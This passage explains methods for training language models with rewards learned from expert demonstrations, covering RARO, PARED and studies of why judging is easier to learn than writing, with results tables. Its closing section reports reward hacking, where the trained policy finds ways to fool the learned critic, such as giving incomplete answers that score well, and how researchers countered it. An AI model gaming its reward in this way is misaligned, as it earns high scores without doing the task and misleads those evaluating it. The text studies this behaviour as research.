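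A reward for the finished answer avoids this sum because the model can reason in any way that works. For mathematics and programming, developers often use a checker, a program that marks the final answer. *Escaping the Verifier* (Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov, 2025) replaces the checker with a reward learned from expert answers. Its method, RARO, uses one language model in two roles.

1. As the *policy*, it reasons about a question and writes an answer.
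2. As the *critic*, it receives this answer and the expert's, and reasons about which is the expert's. It can also declare a tie.
3. In the mathematics tasks, the critic earns 1 for picking the expert's answer and 0.55 for a tie. The policy earns 1 if the critic picks its answer by mistake and 0.6 for a tie.
4. Reinforcement learning updates the model in both roles at once.

With these numbers, the critic does best by declaring a tie unless it is more than 55% sure. Without the tie option, it would have to guess when two answers were equally good, and the policy would learn from random judgments.

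Cai and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 models on three tasks. The first is Countdown, a game of making 24 from four numbers, for which there are 131,000 problems. The second is DeepMath, a set of about 103,000 mathematics problems. The third is writing poems on request, with about 40,000 poems from the Poetry Foundation as demonstrations.

| Training | Countdown, 1.5 billion parameters | DeepMath, 7 billion | Poems judged better than the poet's, 7 billion |
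|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 2.0% | 44.2% | 1.2% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 40.7% | 42.3% | 5.9% |
| Best other method without a checker | 40.4% | 49.3% | 5.1% |
| RARO | 54.4% | 57.5% | 25.0% |
| Reinforcement learning with a checker | 57.7% | 66.2% | not possible |

Only the poems are demonstrations by human experts. GPT-5 wrote the Countdown solutions, and for DeepMath the researchers used final answers without the working. Fine-tuning on DeepMath therefore taught the model to answer immediately, so its poor score is weak evidence of how well cloning would work on a mathematician's full solutions. GPT-5 also wrote the requests for the poems and judged the results. A one-in-four rate of preferring a small model's poem to a published poet's may therefore reflect GPT-5's taste as much as the quality of the poems.

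The DeepMath result also depends less on judging mathematics than it appears to. During training, the critic receives the dataset's final answer alongside the model's, so it can declare a tie when they match without solving the problem. The critic did learn more than how to match answers, though. Cai and colleagues had the 7-billion-parameter model attempt each test problem 16 times, then used the critic to choose among the attempts in a knockout tournament, with no expert answer for comparison. Accuracy rose from 57.8% to 68.4%. For poems, a tournament left the win rate at 25.0%.

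RARO outperforms fine-tuning on Countdown only when it has enough tokens to reason. It scored 33.1% with a limit of 256 tokens, matched fine-tuning at 512, and reached 61.3% at 4,096. Fine-tuning scored 40.7% at every limit.

It is hard to tell from a critic of this kind what poets value. Cai and colleagues say that it may prefer very different answers at different stages of training, and that they can't easily extract a stable set of criteria from it. Wiliński, Liu and Nagpal (2026), in *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans*, try a much smaller reward function. Their method, PARED, measures a few features of each whole answer and trains a simple classifier on them to tell the demonstrations from the model's own answers. They report that PARED brings improvements with or without earlier fine-tuning, and that a single model can adapt its answers to different audiences. PARED's reward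 is closer to Abbeel and Ng's fifteen highway features than to a critic that is itself a language model.

### Why judging may be easier to learn than writing

None of these rewards adds information about the writers, so it is puzzling that they help at all. Swamy and colleagues studied why they do, using people's preferences between summaries of online posts.

One experiment compared two ways of using the same preferences, with the same fine-tuned starting model, optimiser and settings. The direct method trained the model on the preferences. The indirect method first trained a reward model on them, had the language model write 25 summaries of each post, and then trained it to prefer the summary with the highest reward to the one with the lowest. The indirect method did better by 10 to 12 percentage points, with GPT-4o as the judge. It also improved a model that had already been through direct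 training, and needed no new human data to do so.

Swamy and colleagues then tried to rule out other explanations for the gain. If it came from having more training examples, adding posts should have increased it, but almost tripling the number of posts barely helped. The gain also persisted when all the summaries came from one model, although it should have disappeared if reward models simply made better use of varied data.

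That left the earlier explanation, that judging an answer is easier than writing one. In a maze, for instance, a few examples are enough to learn that a good path reaches the exit without going through walls, but a policy has to choose the right direction at every junction.

Two findings support this for summaries. A reward model much smaller than the writing model was almost as good at picking the best summary, and a much larger one was no better. Reward models that scored a whole summary at once also predicted people's preferences better than ones that added up a score for each token, even when both used the same network and data. A score for each token has to reflect how good the finished summary could still be, and working that out is most of what it takes to write one.

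If the explanation is right, the advantage should vanish when judging is as hard as writing. Swamy and colleagues created two such cases. In the first, the summaries were only two words long, which left hardly any planning to do, and the advantage shrank to about one percentage point. In the second, where a summary's score was its word overlap with a particular human summary, the advantage disappeared. A judge would have to know that human summary, and anyone who knows it can write it down. The advantage should also vanish with unlimited data, because the examples would then show what to write in every case, but it stayed about the same across all the amounts of data they tried.

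RARO's results partly fit this pattern. With a 1.5-billion-parameter model, RARO beat the best other method that doesn't use a checker by 13.7 points on Countdown, where checking an answer takes only quick arithmetic, and by 3.6 points on DeepMath, where checking an answer can mean solving the problem again. The two tasks also differ in other ways, including what the demonstrations contain, so ease of checking may not fully explain the gap.

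### Fooling the reward, and paying for it

A reward model that learns to distinguish human answers from a language model's can use any difference between them. If the human writers gave short answers, it may reward brevity, and the language model can raise its score by giving incomplete answers. This is called *reward hacking*, and Sun and van der Schaar identify it as a reason simple reward modelling can fail when it learns from demonstrations.

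Repeating the loop helps because answers that exploit the reward become examples of what to mark down in the next round. Li and colleagues ran only one round, so they had no such correction. Cai and colleagues updated the critic continuously, but their policy still found one way to exploit it after another, and returned to old ones once the critic no longer marked them down. They fixed this by drawing half of the critic's examples from a store of all earlier answers. When they removed the store, the critic eventually rated every comparison a tie, and the smallest model's DeepMath score fell from 41.3% to 35.4%, about the same as with fine-tuning. On the poems, the rewards swung up and down during training even with the store.

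Wulfmeier and colleagues had similar trouble with the kind of adversarial method that Causal GAIL is based on. It worked on T5 only if they started from a fine-tuned model, and they found it very hard to keep stable on PaLM 2. It was also slower. One update of the largest T5 model took 1.0 seconds with fine-tuning, 1.4 seconds with their own method, and 3.2 seconds with the adversarial method, including 1.8 seconds to generate the answers it needed.

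Cai and colleagues used 8 graphics processors to fine-tune the 7-billion-parameter model and 32 to train it with RARO. Each RARO step took 15% longer on Countdown and 32% longer on DeepMath than a step of reinforcement learning from a checker. RARO also needed more steps, because the critic has to learn to judge before its rewards are useful. Where a checker exists, using it takes less compute and is more accurate. A learned reward is better suited to work such as poetry, where no one can write a checker, but there it is also hardest to tell whether the model has improved or has only learned to get high scores from the judge.
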